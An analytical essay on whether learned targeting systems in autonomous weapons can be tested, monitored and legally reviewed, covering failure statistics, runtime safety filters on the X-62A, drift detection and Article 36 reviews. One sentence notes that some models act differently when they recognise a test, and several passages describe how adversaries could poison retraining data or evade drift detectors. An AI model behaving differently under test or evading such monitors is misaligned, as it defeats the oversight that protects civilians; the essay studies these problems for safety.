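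Much of the disagreement is about whether people can predict a weapon that they do not understand. Wood's comparison with dogs works when the next situation resembles earlier ones. It fails for the drone that spares markets because they are cluttered, since a year of working with it would only make a handler surer that it spares civilians. Handlers cannot tell from experience when a proxy is about to diverge from the goal, because until then the two have always gone together. Wood also worries too little about the opacity of the AlphaDogfight agents. He thinks it matters less because dogfights leave little room for ethically suspect surprises, but Heron's agents often broke the altitude limit until the company corrected them, and Falco came close to collisions.

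But a legal requirement to explain the network would not necessarily have caught the cluttered markets, because that depends on what counts as an explanation. If a heat map is enough, developers can comply by producing a picture that might equally explain a flute, and the requirement becomes the box-ticking that Wood warned about. If the law requires a faithful description of everything the network responds to, no deep network that recognizes targets in pictures could pass today, so the requirement would amount to a ban on them. Some supporters of the requirement may want that ban, but if so they should argue for it directly.

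A regulation could also set an intermediate requirement. Developers would have to state which features their weapon relies on and show that its decisions change as stated when someone alters those features, singly and together. They could do this now for most recognizers, but only for features that someone has thought to list.

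## Can testing predict what a learned rule will do?

Developers can test a network even if they can't interpret its internal workings, by showing it scenes and comparing what it does with what it should have done. Whether the results are useful depends on what someone needs to know. A ministry buying a thousand drones wants to know how often they will attack the wrong targets, while a lieutenant about to launch one at a particular street wants to know what it will do there.

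### How often it fails and what it will do next

In *Autonomy, Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) distinguishes reliability, a measure of how often a system fails, from predictability, a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance. Holland Michel (2020), in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR, also separates how consistently a system performs from how far anyone can anticipate its individual actions. A search drone may find its target on nearly every flight and still take routes that nobody could have guessed.

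A system with worse average performance can be more predictable. Suppose drone A makes a mistake on 20 of 1,000 flights, with no discernible pattern. Drone B makes a mistake on all 100 of its flights in snow and on none of its other 900. A commander can avoid drone B's mistakes by grounding it when it snows, but no such precaution exists for drone A. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues on similar grounds that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. This advice helps only if someone has noticed the link to snow and the flights can wait for better weather. In *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022) define predictability as how well one can answer the question "what will an AI system do?", and they apply it to wrong results as well as right ones.

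Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, describe a drone's predictability as neither static nor universally measurable, because it depends on the surroundings and on how well the users understand the system. A manufacturer therefore can't give a drone one predictability rating that holds for every place and every user. A crew that has flown a drone over one valley for a year may know what to expect from it when a new crew would not.

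Holland Michel's second study, *Known Unknowns*, is gloomier. According to UNIDIR (2021), it concludes that the data a weapon collects in war will often differ from the data used to develop it, and that the resulting failures are both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. The claim that they are impossible to anticipate goes too far if it means kinds of failure, since anyone can anticipate that a recognizer will sometimes mistake a tractor for a tank. It is more convincing if it means that nobody can predict which tractor the recognizer will get wrong, or when.

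Accounts from 2025 are little more optimistic. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still lists poor, scarce and biased data as a cause of unpredictable and possibly unlawful outcomes. Kuntz (2025) writes that the US Department of Defense does not appear to be developing the tools it needs to assess the accuracy of its military AI systematically, let alone predict it. Later that year, the department issued its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for testers of systems that have few or no human operators. Better procedures should help, but arithmetic also limits what any number of tests can establish.

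### What a clean record proves

Suppose a weapon fails each trial with some unknown probability p, independently of the other trials. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians conventionally exclude any value of p that would have needed luck with a chance below 5%. The highest value that survives is the solution of

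(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For 27 trials, the rule gives 11.1%, slightly more than the exact bound of 10.5%. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 trials, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

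| Clean trials in a row | Highest failure rate not excluded | Failures this would allow in 10,000 uses | Time needed at ten trials a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% | 1,050 | 3 days |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 1 month |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 8 years |

A weapon that fails one time in ten would still get through 27 trials without a failure about 6% of the time, so 27 clean trials aren't enough to distinguish it from a flawless weapon with much confidence.

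The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the weapon is safe. If the true failure rate were above 10.5%, fewer than one in twenty series of 27 trials would have no failures. Calculating a probability for the rate itself requires an assumption about how likely each rate was before the trials. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, then after 27 trials without a failure there is a 95% probability that the rate is below about 10.1%, so the two methods give similar limits in this case.

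If one failure occurs during testing, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 then takes about 47,000 trials. If developers retrain the network to remove the failure, the trial count starts again at zero because the network is new.

The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across the mix of scenes the testers used. Suppose that 30 of the 30,000 clean trials included soldiers trying to surrender. The ministry can say that the weapon fails less than once in 10,000 flights, but the 30 surrender trials leave open a failure rate of up to 9.5% in flights that meet a surrender. The other 29,970 trials provide very little evidence about how the weapon will behave in those flights.

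### How war breaks the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble the weapon's later use, that nobody picks inputs to cause a failure, and that the weapon does not change after testing. A peacetime test programme can come close to meeting all four assumptions, but war undermines each of them.

Independence is the easiest condition to violate without noticing. If a frozen recognizer's software contains no randomness, it always gives the same answer for the same picture, so replaying 27 scenes a thousand times still amounts to 27 trials. Video has nearly the same problem. If a developer has 30,000 frames from 300 flights, but the frames from one flight mostly succeed or fail together, she has closer to 300 trials, and her bound is about 1% rather than 0.01%.

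The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), which advises the Pentagon, points out that autonomous machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways. Suppose an army sends 100 such drones into a town every day, and each has a 1% chance of failing that day. If they fail independently, about one drone fails each day. If they all fail on the same scenes, the average is the same, but months pass without a failure and then all 100 fail at once. Testing single drones also reveals little about a swarm because, as Spazian and colleagues note, interactions between autonomous systems can create unintended feedback loops.

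Random trials measure how often failures occur when nobody is trying to cause them. Suppose a recognizer makes mistakes only on scenes that contain a certain pattern of stripes, which occurs in one scene in 10,000. An enemy who discovers this can paint the stripes on every roof he wants the weapon to hit, or on every tank he wants it to ignore, and so largely control the failure rate. If he captures one working drone from a fleet with identical parameters, he can search for such patterns by running thousands of trials of his own.

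The last assumption fails whenever the weapon learns in the field or receives new software. It can also fail in effect when the weapon stays the same, because armies change their uniforms, vehicles and habits. *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, defines a predictable weapon as one that does what people anticipated within the task limits of its design, but conditions in a war may fall outside those limits.

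### How a wrong goal passes every test

The game-playing agent learned to run right, although its developers wanted it to fetch a coin. It would have passed any number of tests with the coin at the right-hand end. Passing a million such tests would have correctly put its failure rate on those levels below 3 in a million, but that estimate would not have applied to levels with the coin elsewhere.

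Developers hold some pictures back from training and test the network on those, which is a good defence against a network that may simply memorise its training pictures. But the held-back pictures come from the same collection, so a proxy that works in the training pictures works in them too. The test can't expose goal misgeneralization unless it happens to include a revealing scene, such as an emitter without a vehicle.

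If such revealing scenes make up a share α of the collection, the chance that n random scenes include none of them is (1 − α)ⁿ. By the rule of three, testers need about 3/α scenes for a 95% chance of including at least one. If one scene in 10,000 is revealing, they need about 30,000 scenes for that chance of seeing the weapon make even one mistake, and somebody may well attribute that mistake to a bad label. If the collection has no revealing scenes, no amount of testing on it is enough.

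A correct answer on a test also doesn't show why the weapon gave it. A drone that spares markets only because they are cluttered would still get full marks. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a clean record may show only how they act when they can tell they are being tested.

### Does computability theory rule out a reliable test?

A more sweeping objection is mathematical. In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) argue that no machine can always tell whether a program will behave well. In their example, an engineer whom everyone has reason to distrust delivers software for a railway switch, with its source code. A robot has to decide whether any input could make the software send a train onto a track where people are working. If so, the robot must keep the engineer in custody,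 and if not, it must let her go. No program for the robot gets every such case right, even though the software is deterministic and the robot has all of its code.

The proof begins with the halting problem, which Alan Turing showed in 1936 to have no general solution. Suppose a program A could always determine whether any given program stops on any given input. Then one could write a program A′ that takes the text of a program and uses A to check whether that program stops when it runs on its own text. A′ loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When A′ runs on its own text, it therefore stops if A's answer is that it loops, and loops if A's answer is that it stops. A is wrong in both cases, which contradicts the assumption, so A can't exist.

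Englert and colleagues then turn this into a problem about the switch. For any program B and input y, they describe switch software that reads a signal of length n, runs B on y for n steps and sends the train towards the workers only if B has stopped by then. This software always finishes quickly, so it can't get stuck in an endless loop. But a signal that sends the train towards the workers exists exactly when B eventually stops on y. A robot that could judge all switch software correctly could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

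Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, generalises the result. It applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs compute rather than how their code is written. No procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has such a property. An example is never outputting an order to attack when the input shows a hospital.

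The theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program, so a procedure that fails on some programs may still work on the one in the weapon. Englert and colleagues concede that the troublesome cases may be rare and contrived. They also recommend that the law require makers to supply a computer-checkable proof that their software meets its specification. This is consistent with the theorem because a maker can choose to write software that is easy to prove things about. For example, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes the use of model checking, an automated search through a system's possible states, to provide guarantees about an autonomous aircraft's plans when they involved ethical decisions.

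Under the theorem, the designers can also still choose which mistakes the robot makes. If it refused to approve any software without a proof of safety, it would never approve dangerous software, but it would detain some honest engineers for ever. That counts as a failure in the railway story, because the robot has to free the innocent. An army that rejected a few safe weapons because nobody could prove them safe would be making a much less serious mistake.

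Both theorems are about machines with unlimited memory, but a drone's computer has finite memory. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states. If it runs without new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. Testers could in principle find out which by running it until one or the other happens. A frozen recognizer is simpler still. It performs a fixed number of steps on each picture, and its camera can produce only finitely many pictures, so testers could in principle try them all.

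Testing every possible input is realistic only when the inputs are very small. A controller that reads five numbers, each with 100 possible levels, has 10 billion possible inputs, and a computer that checks a million a second can test them all in under three hours. But a picture of ten by ten pixels, each black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. For a colour picture with 150,528 brightness values, the size that a common image classifier takes, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits.

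Without an exact description of a surrendering soldier, testers would have nothing to compare a weapon's outputs with, even if they had an infinitely fast computer. Formal proofs face the same difficulty. For weapons that recognise targets in pictures, the lack of such a description is a much more immediate obstacle than any in computability theory.

Englert and colleagues worry that a government might use their result to excuse a massacre as an "unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". That would be a poor excuse, because the theorem shows that a general method must fail somewhere, which is no reason to think that a particular weapon had to hit a particular hospital.

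### Looking for failures instead of waiting for them

So far the testers have drawn scenes at random, but in a simulator they can also stage rare events as often as they like. A simulator that runs 1,000 one-minute flights at a time finishes 30,000 in half an hour, which would take eight years at ten real flights a day. If one flight in 1,000 includes a surrender, 30,000 random flights contain about 30 surrenders. If the weapon makes no mistake in those 30, the upper bound on its error rate in surrenders is 9.5%. If the testers instead stage 3,000 different surrenders and the weapon makes no mistake, the bound falls to 0.1% with a tenth as many flights.

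Suppose the testers list 20 features of a scene, such as light, season, the presence of a radar emitter and the presence of a military vehicle, and give each five settings. There are about 95 trillion combinations, but a few dozen well-chosen scenes are enough to include every possible pair of settings at least once, because each scene contains 190 pairs, one for every pair of features. One of those scenes will have an emitter and no vehicle, and the weapon that learned to attack emitters will attack the emitter. Well-chosen scenes can therefore expose a wrong goal that a much larger random test would probably miss, provided that the testers included emitters in their list.

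A program can also search for failures. It starts from a scene in which the weapon only just holds fire, then shifts the light, the angle or the position of a lorry a little and keeps whichever changes bring the weapon closer to attacking. The search ends when the weapon attacks or when the program can find no small change that brings it closer. The adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in training works similarly.

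A real enemy chooses the inputs a weapon receives, and the best way to test for this is with red teams, groups of people who play the enemy and try to make the weapon fail. Red teams can also think of tests nobody has listed, such as hanging washing over a lorry when a search program would only move the lorry around.

Searches and red teams can prove that a system has a failure, which developers can then work on. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the team may just not have thought of the scenes that cause failures, and the rule of three doesn't apply to trials that weren't a random sample. It makes sense to search first, repair what turns up, and then measure the repaired system's failure rate on fresh random scenes.

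All of this testing is only as good as the simulator. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with how well it performs in operations. It also wants the Pentagon to adapt its safety rules for tests, since the risk to life is different when a machine has no crew. Testers might then fly a real drone into smoke or jamming where they would not risk a pilot.

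### What self-driving cars ran into

Armies rarely publish their failures, but American makers of self-driving cars must report crashes that happen while the automation is engaged. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, Cummings (2026) uses those reports to predict what could go wrong with weapons. Mary Cummings is a former US Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. She sorts the 2023 crashes in California by cause and notes which causes the industry had anticipated when it designed the cars.

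| Cause | Share of crashes | Anticipated in design? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections, where the car brakes for something that isn't there | 50% | No |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | No |
| Missed detections | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistakes | 7% | Yes |

By this count, five in six crashes came from problems that didn't appear until the cars were on real streets. The designers surely knew that other people do unexpected things in traffic, so they must have been surprised by how badly the cars coped.

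The worst case Cummings describes happened at night in San Francisco in 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving car from the company Cruise. The Cruise car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath, where it had no sensors. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cummings adds that the car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier and had sped up. A list of test scenes could easily include a pedestrian in the road, a collision and a car pulling over, but never combine them in a scene where the car pulls over with the pedestrian underneath.

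Cummings infers the false detections behind the 50% figure largely from cars that other drivers hit from behind, which is why she calls them "possible". She finds the share alarming because only about 30% of crashes between human drivers are of this type. But the share can rise without any increase in these crashes. If human drivers have 30 such crashes and 70 others over some distance, a car that has 30 such crashes and only 30 others has a share of 50%, even though it is safer. We would need the number of crashes per mile to show that phantom braking is more common than human error of the same kind. The percentages do support her narrower claim that the designers had failed to foresee the most frequent types of crash.

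She concludes that armies which test learned weapons only in simulation may never discover their hidden faults, and that governments should build physical test ranges and share them. She also wants more openness, noting that airlines solved many problems with cockpit automation in the 1990s by exchanging accident reports. Her paper is weaker on generative AI, where some of the evidence concerns GPT-4, a 2023 model, but her argument for physical testing does not depend on that part.

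A test range would catch some problems that a simulator misses. Cummings suspects that shadows and a low sun cause some of the false detections, and a camera on an outdoor range will record both in the evening, even if no programmer thought of them. A range is less good at reproducing the odd behavior of strangers, because the people on it are staff. Car makers learned about that behavior by driving among the public, which did the public some harm. According to Cummings, every car company also relies on remote human operators to get its cars out of difficulty, and weapons move too fast for that kind of supervision.

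The bigger difference is in the number of realistic trials. A car company collects them every day as its cars drive. A weapon that attacks people has no peaceful use that would supply them, so the first 30,000 trials that resemble its use in war would be real attacks.

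## Can learned behaviour be monitored and limited after deployment?

If the first realistic trials of a weapon are real attacks, someone has to monitor and limit it while it is in use. The best-documented attempt to do this with a learned controller used the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tests flight control programs. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA installed machine-learned agents on the aircraft and let them fly it.

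### Two hundred limits and a safety pilot

A system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s protects the X-62A from its agents. The system monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current, an aviation news service. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disengages the agent, stabilises the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The pilot can also disengage the agent. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said every test had been low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying.

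*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes runtime assurance as a filter between the aircraft and a primary controller, which may be a person or a network. The filter receives the aircraft's state and the controller's command, and passes on either that command or a safe replacement. It uses no information about how the controller arrived at the command, so engineers don't have to verify the filter again when they change the controller.

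The X-62A team used that freedom heavily. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. According to Aerospace America, engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already airborne, and DARPA switched between different companies' agents. The engineers did not change the safety trips, which Gray considered "hugely important".

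Even a limit on altitude takes some care to enforce. Suppose the floor is 1,000 metres and the aircraft is descending at 200 metres per second. If pulling up reduces the rate of descent by 40 metres per second every second, the aircraft takes five seconds to level out and loses 200²/(2 × 40) = 500 metres. The filter therefore has to take over by 1,500 metres. If it took over only at the floor, the aircraft would level out at 500 metres.

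Guardrails, a newer filter that Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, repeats this kind of calculation throughout the flight. It predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, such as a return to level flight, and computes

h_I(x) = min{ h_b(x_T), min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of h(x_t) }

Here x is the current state, x_t is the state predicted t seconds into the manoeuvre, and h is the margin to the limit. The term h_b measures whether the aircraft has safely recovered after T seconds. In the example, h is the altitude minus 1,000, so an aircraft diving through 2,000 metres has an h_I of 500, provided it recovers within T seconds. As h_I falls towards zero, Guardrails mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's command.

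Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights. The limits on g-force, altitude and position held every time, even when the human pilot deliberately tried to break them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports no flight in which the filter restrained a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) does apply a related filter to a network trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulation of the same aircraft. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes blended control as hard to verify because the handover is continuous, and favours a design that switches to a backup, much as the safety trips do.

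### What the flights have shown

In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet, nose to nose. According to Kohler, who writes for the Air Force, the safety pilots never had to use their switch in these fights. An auditor would learn more from the number of automatic trips, because each trip marks a moment when an agent was heading for a limit, but neither Kohler nor Aerospace America gives that number. The Air Force and DARPA have also not disclosed how often the agents won.

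In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that an agent had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the X-62A, as Army Recognition reports in *U.S. Air Force's X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin's Tactical AI*. Two more test series followed in April. In one of them, HAVE HEAT, an agent used a live infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet, whereas earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor data, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Lockheed Martin, which built the agent, reports 27 intercepts in eight flights in *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) but does not give the number of attempts.

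The other series, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested rules meant to stop an autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by its users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* mentions the rules but gives no results for them.

Agents have since moved to ordinary F-16s, in which a pilot can flip a switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) announced this in July and quoted its programme manager, James Valpiani, as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far anyone can trust it. In October an F-22 pilot gave orders to a YFQ-44A, a jet that flies uncrewed and so had no safety pilot aboard. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* doesn't specify whether the jet's autonomy software was trained.

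### Limits on what a sensor can measure

Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as an inequality on the state of the system, φ(x) ≥ 0. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 metres apart, φ is the distance between them minus 30. Limits on altitude, speed, area and time fit the same form because instruments measure these quantities.

Such limits work even if nobody has discovered what the controller learned. For example, a no-fly zone over the town would stop the imaginary drone that came to prefer flying over houses. Its developers might also discover the preference from the record of interventions, which would show the drone repeatedly turning towards the rooftops. Similarly, a boundary that excluded the harbour would protect the weather stations there from the weapon that attacks radar emitters, and a cap of three attacks per mission would reduce the damage elsewhere.

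The filter can only be as reliable as the measurements it uses. If an enemy's jammer shifts the drone's estimate of its position by two kilometres, the filter will enforce the boundary two kilometres from where it should be. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that a guarantee no longer holds when the real system differs significantly from the mathematical model on which the guarantee is based.

Now suppose an army wants the filter to enforce "do not fire at a person who is surrendering". No instrument measures surrender. The filter would need a trained classifier to give each person a score s(x) between 0 and 1. The limit then becomes

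0.5 − s(x) ≥ 0

An engineer could prove that the filter always enforces this, but the proof would cover only the score, which could be wrong about the person. If everyone who surrendered in the training pictures had raised hands, a wounded man lying beside his rifle might score 0.1, and the filter would let the weapon fire. The filter now contains a second learned decision rule, which developers would have to interpret and test like the first.

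A second classifier can still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the weapon's own network fails to recognise 10% of surrenders, and so does the classifier in the filter. If their failures are independent, both will miss only 1% of surrenders. If the developers trained them on the same footage, both may miss the same surrenders, up to the full 10%. Tests with staged surrenders can show whether the real figure is closer to 1% or 10%, but only for the kinds of surrender that somebody thinks to stage.

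### What records and alarms would reveal

Other tools could help people find out what the weapon has learned, though they don't stop it at a boundary. The most useful is a full log of the sensor data, the network's outputs and the version of the parameters in use.

Suppose the harbour weapon destroys a weather station. Developers can replay the recorded scene in a copy of the network, remove one object at a time and find, perhaps within an afternoon, that the weapon was responding to the radar signal. But they can do this only after the strike, and only if somebody notices that the target was wrong and the log survives. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any log it has not already transmitted.

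Replay can also reveal a problem before anyone is hurt, if the log includes occasions when the weapon held fire. The drone that spared markets because they were cluttered would have a year of such scenes on record. If developers removed the stalls from those scenes, left the people in and replayed them, they would see the drone decide to attack. But they would have to think to question good behaviour, which people do less often than they question a disaster.

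An alarm for unfamiliar inputs can go off earlier, before an attack. One common design compares the features the network extracts from a scene with those it extracted from its training scenes, and raises the alarm when the distance between them is too large. A policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes a case in which such an alarm might well have gone off. The Pentagon's Maven system had learned mainly from imagery of Afghanistan and did poorly in Ukraine until analysts added pictures from there.

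The alarm indicates that the weapon's inputs differ from its training data, but it doesn't show what rule the weapon has learned. It would probably not go off at the weather station, because radar signals and buildings were both common in training, and ten scenes even had an emitter without a vehicle. The alarm also relies on the network's own features. If the network never learned to distinguish raised hands from lowered ones, a man who surrenders produces the same features as a man who fights, and no calculation on those features can separate them. ARI's statement that neither the operator nor the system can flag a confident error in real time is right about this man, but it is too strong in general, because the alarm can flag an unfamiliar landscape such as one full of snow.

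Drift detection looks for changes across many scenes instead of judging one at a time. The first two columns of figures below repeat the invented training and harbour scenes, and the third adds another region.

| Per 1,000 scenes | Training | Harbour | Second region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emitter and military vehicle | 490 | 400 | 350 |
| Emitter only | 10 | 300 | 150 |
| Vehicle only | 10 | 100 | 150 |
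| Neither | 490 | 200 | 350 |
| All scenes with an emitter | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| All scenes with a vehicle | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Attacks under the rule "attack emitters" | 500 | 700 | 500 |
| Attacks with no vehicle present | 10 | 300 | 150 |

In the harbour, counting emitters is enough to detect the change from training. Under training conditions, about 50 of 100 scenes would contain an emitter, give or take 5, but the detector would find about 70. By then the weapon would already have attacked around 30 lone emitters. In the second region, emitters, vehicles and attacks are each exactly as frequent as in training, so a detector that counts them separately finds no change, although 30% of the attacks hit something other than a military vehicle.

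A detector that counted combinations would detect that lone emitters had risen from 1% of scenes to 15%. But somebody would have to choose that combination, and the detector would need a reliable way to recognise vehicles. Watching every combination brings false alarms. Twenty features make 190 pairs, and if each pair has a 1% chance of a false alarm at every check, each check produces about two on average.

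If the parameters change only between missions, the findings from replay stay valid until the next update, although freezing the parameters reveals nothing by itself. If the weapon learns in flight, developers need a copy of the parameters from the moment of the attack. A copy of a network with ten million parameters takes up only about 40 megabytes, but each copy may follow a slightly different rule.

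### When nobody can intervene

All of these tools work best when a person receives the warning, understands it and has time to respond. ARI points out that autonomy is most useful when the enemy has cut a weapon's communications link, which is also when nobody can call the weapon back. For those cases, somebody has to decide before launch how the weapon will respond to an onboard alarm, for example by holding fire and flying home.

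Even with a working link, the weapon may act faster than a person can judge. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his instructor shouted at him to recover and how an automatic system rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up. In the 2003 Iraq war, the operator of a Patriot battery had less than ten seconds to decide whether an approaching object was hostile. It was a friendly Tornado jet, and the battery shot it down. A computer could calculate the F-16's distance to the ground, but judging whether the Tornado was friendly depended on an identification that the system had got wrong.

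The US Army then put Patriot launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. According to ARI, an officer later ordered launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, but the order automatically triggered an attack on a second friendly aircraft. The crew didn't foresee this, even though Patriot follows written rules.

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. It argues that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their awareness keeps improving up to about seven. The evidence comes partly from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The proposal exempts defensive systems that must respond without delay, so it might well exempt Patriot, whose accidents are its main example. For the harbour weapon, five seconds might be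 enough to see that there is no tank in the picture, but would not be enough to work out that the weapon had been following radar signals all along.

A large fleet is harder to test if each weapon keeps learning by itself. If a hundred drones with identical frozen parameters each fly 30 missions without a mistake, they provide 3,000 clean trials of one rule, enough to put its failure rate below about 0.1%. If each drone has learned something different, there are a hundred rules with at most 30 trials each, and any one of them could fail nearly one time in ten. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* reports that DARPA plans to test several AI-controlled F-16s together, but this does not mean that the aircraft will learn separately in flight.

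Enemies can also influence the data a weapon learns from. Suppose they paint blue stripes on decoys. Damage reports show that the decoys were not tanks, so retraining teaches the network to hold fire at blue stripes, and the enemy then paints stripes on real tanks. An enemy can also avoid drift detection by changing scenes gradually. If the share of scenes with an emitter rises by one percentage point a week, it goes from 50% to 70% in 20 weeks, but comparing each week's 1,000 scenes with the previous week's will show nothing unusual. Comparing each week's scenes with the original training scenes would catch the change.

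The X-62A flights provide little evidence about such enemies. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the aircraft had no real sensors and faced no contested surroundings or uncooperative adversaries. HAVE HEAT has since added a real sensor, but the published accounts describe no attempt to deceive the agent.

### Updating at the pace of battle

Some soldiers think a weapon is more dangerous if its software stays the same than if it changes. West, Keene and colleagues make this case for the Australian Army in *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*. They want a unit that can retrain, check and distribute a fielded model within 24 to 72 hours, so that a drone could learn to recognise a new enemy uniform overnight.

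West and colleagues give examples of how quickly a fixed recognizer can become useless. In an exercise, US Marines got past an AI surveillance camera by somersaulting and by hiding under cardboard boxes, because its training had included nothing similar. In Ukraine in 2022, new Russian camouflage confused the recognition software on reconnaissance drones, and soldiers and volunteer technicians fixed it within days by retraining it on new pictures. West and colleagues believe that a retrained camera would have caught the Marines on later days. That is plausible if the Marines had used the same tricks again, but they might have thought of new ones.

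A frozen weapon can also be worse for civilians. The harbour weapon will keep attacking weather stations until someone retrains it, even if its developers understand the fault. This is the strongest case for adaptation, because forbidding updates to keep weapons auditable means accepting those strikes.

West and colleagues want changes to be made between engagements, within boundaries approved in advance and after trials in a simulated copy of the system. They do not ask for weapons that learn during combat, which they call unrealistic with current technology. They also criticise improvised patches like the Ukrainian one, which may bypass quality checks and leave drones in the same force with different software. Their proposal is very different from what worries Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security Newswire, a weapon that changes its behaviour in flight.

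The main precedent West and colleagues cite is that air forces already update the threat libraries of electronic warfare aircraft in or near the combat zone. These libraries are lists of radar signatures, and an engineer can normally add one without altering the others. The precedent is less reassuring for learned systems because retraining a network has wider effects, as with the imaginary update that taught a weapon to spare green ambulances and attack white aid lorries. The boundaries that West and colleagues propose, such as permitted types of model and permitted inputs, would not have prevented this. They also want updates to avoid full recertification, and they consider a system unfit for the purpose if validating it takes weeks.

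Developers would have time for a quicker check before releasing an update. They can run the old and new versions on the same stored scenes and list every decision that changed. For the 1,000 protected vehicles in that example, the list has 100 green ambulances that the weapon now spares and 40 lorries that it now attacks. A reviewer could read these 140 entries in an hour and send the update back. In three days, developers can also run millions of simulated flights but only a few dozen real ones, and new camouflage or a new sensor fault may show up only in the real ones.

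Updates between missions can be audited if the whole force uses one frozen version at a time and developers test each version on the same set of scenes. Armies would have to keep old scenes in that set, even when dropping them would save time, because the tests can reveal a change in how the weapon treats lorries, for example, only if the set still includes pictures of lorries. Learning during a mission makes auditing nearly impossible, because nobody can review the changed decisions before the weapon acts on them.

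The X-62A's engineers could upload new software to the aircraft in flight because the worst they feared was a crash or a collision, and the safety trips and the pilot guarded against both, regardless of what the agent had learned. Nobody has built a comparable safeguard for target selection.

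## What do law and military policy require of a learned decision rule?

No mechanism can reliably stop a learned weapon from choosing the wrong person, so the legal review before its use is important. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each party to determine whether using a new weapon would violate international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a weapon, so a state that buys a drone abroad must review it even if only the seller has the training data.

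Article 36 sets no procedure and no standard of proof, and it doesn't require a state to publish the result. Only a handful of states are known to conduct such reviews. One is the United States, which began its reviews before the protocol existed and never joined it. Lawyers disagree about how far a similar duty binds states outside the protocol.

### Reviewing the choice of target

A review of a shell or rifle mostly concerns the weapon itself, such as whether it causes needless suffering or is too inaccurate to aim at a particular target. Whether a soldier shoots the right person depends on training and orders, which reviewers normally leave aside. When the weapon selects the target, they also have to consider the law on targeting. The weapon must distinguish civilians from combatants, and its use must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain.

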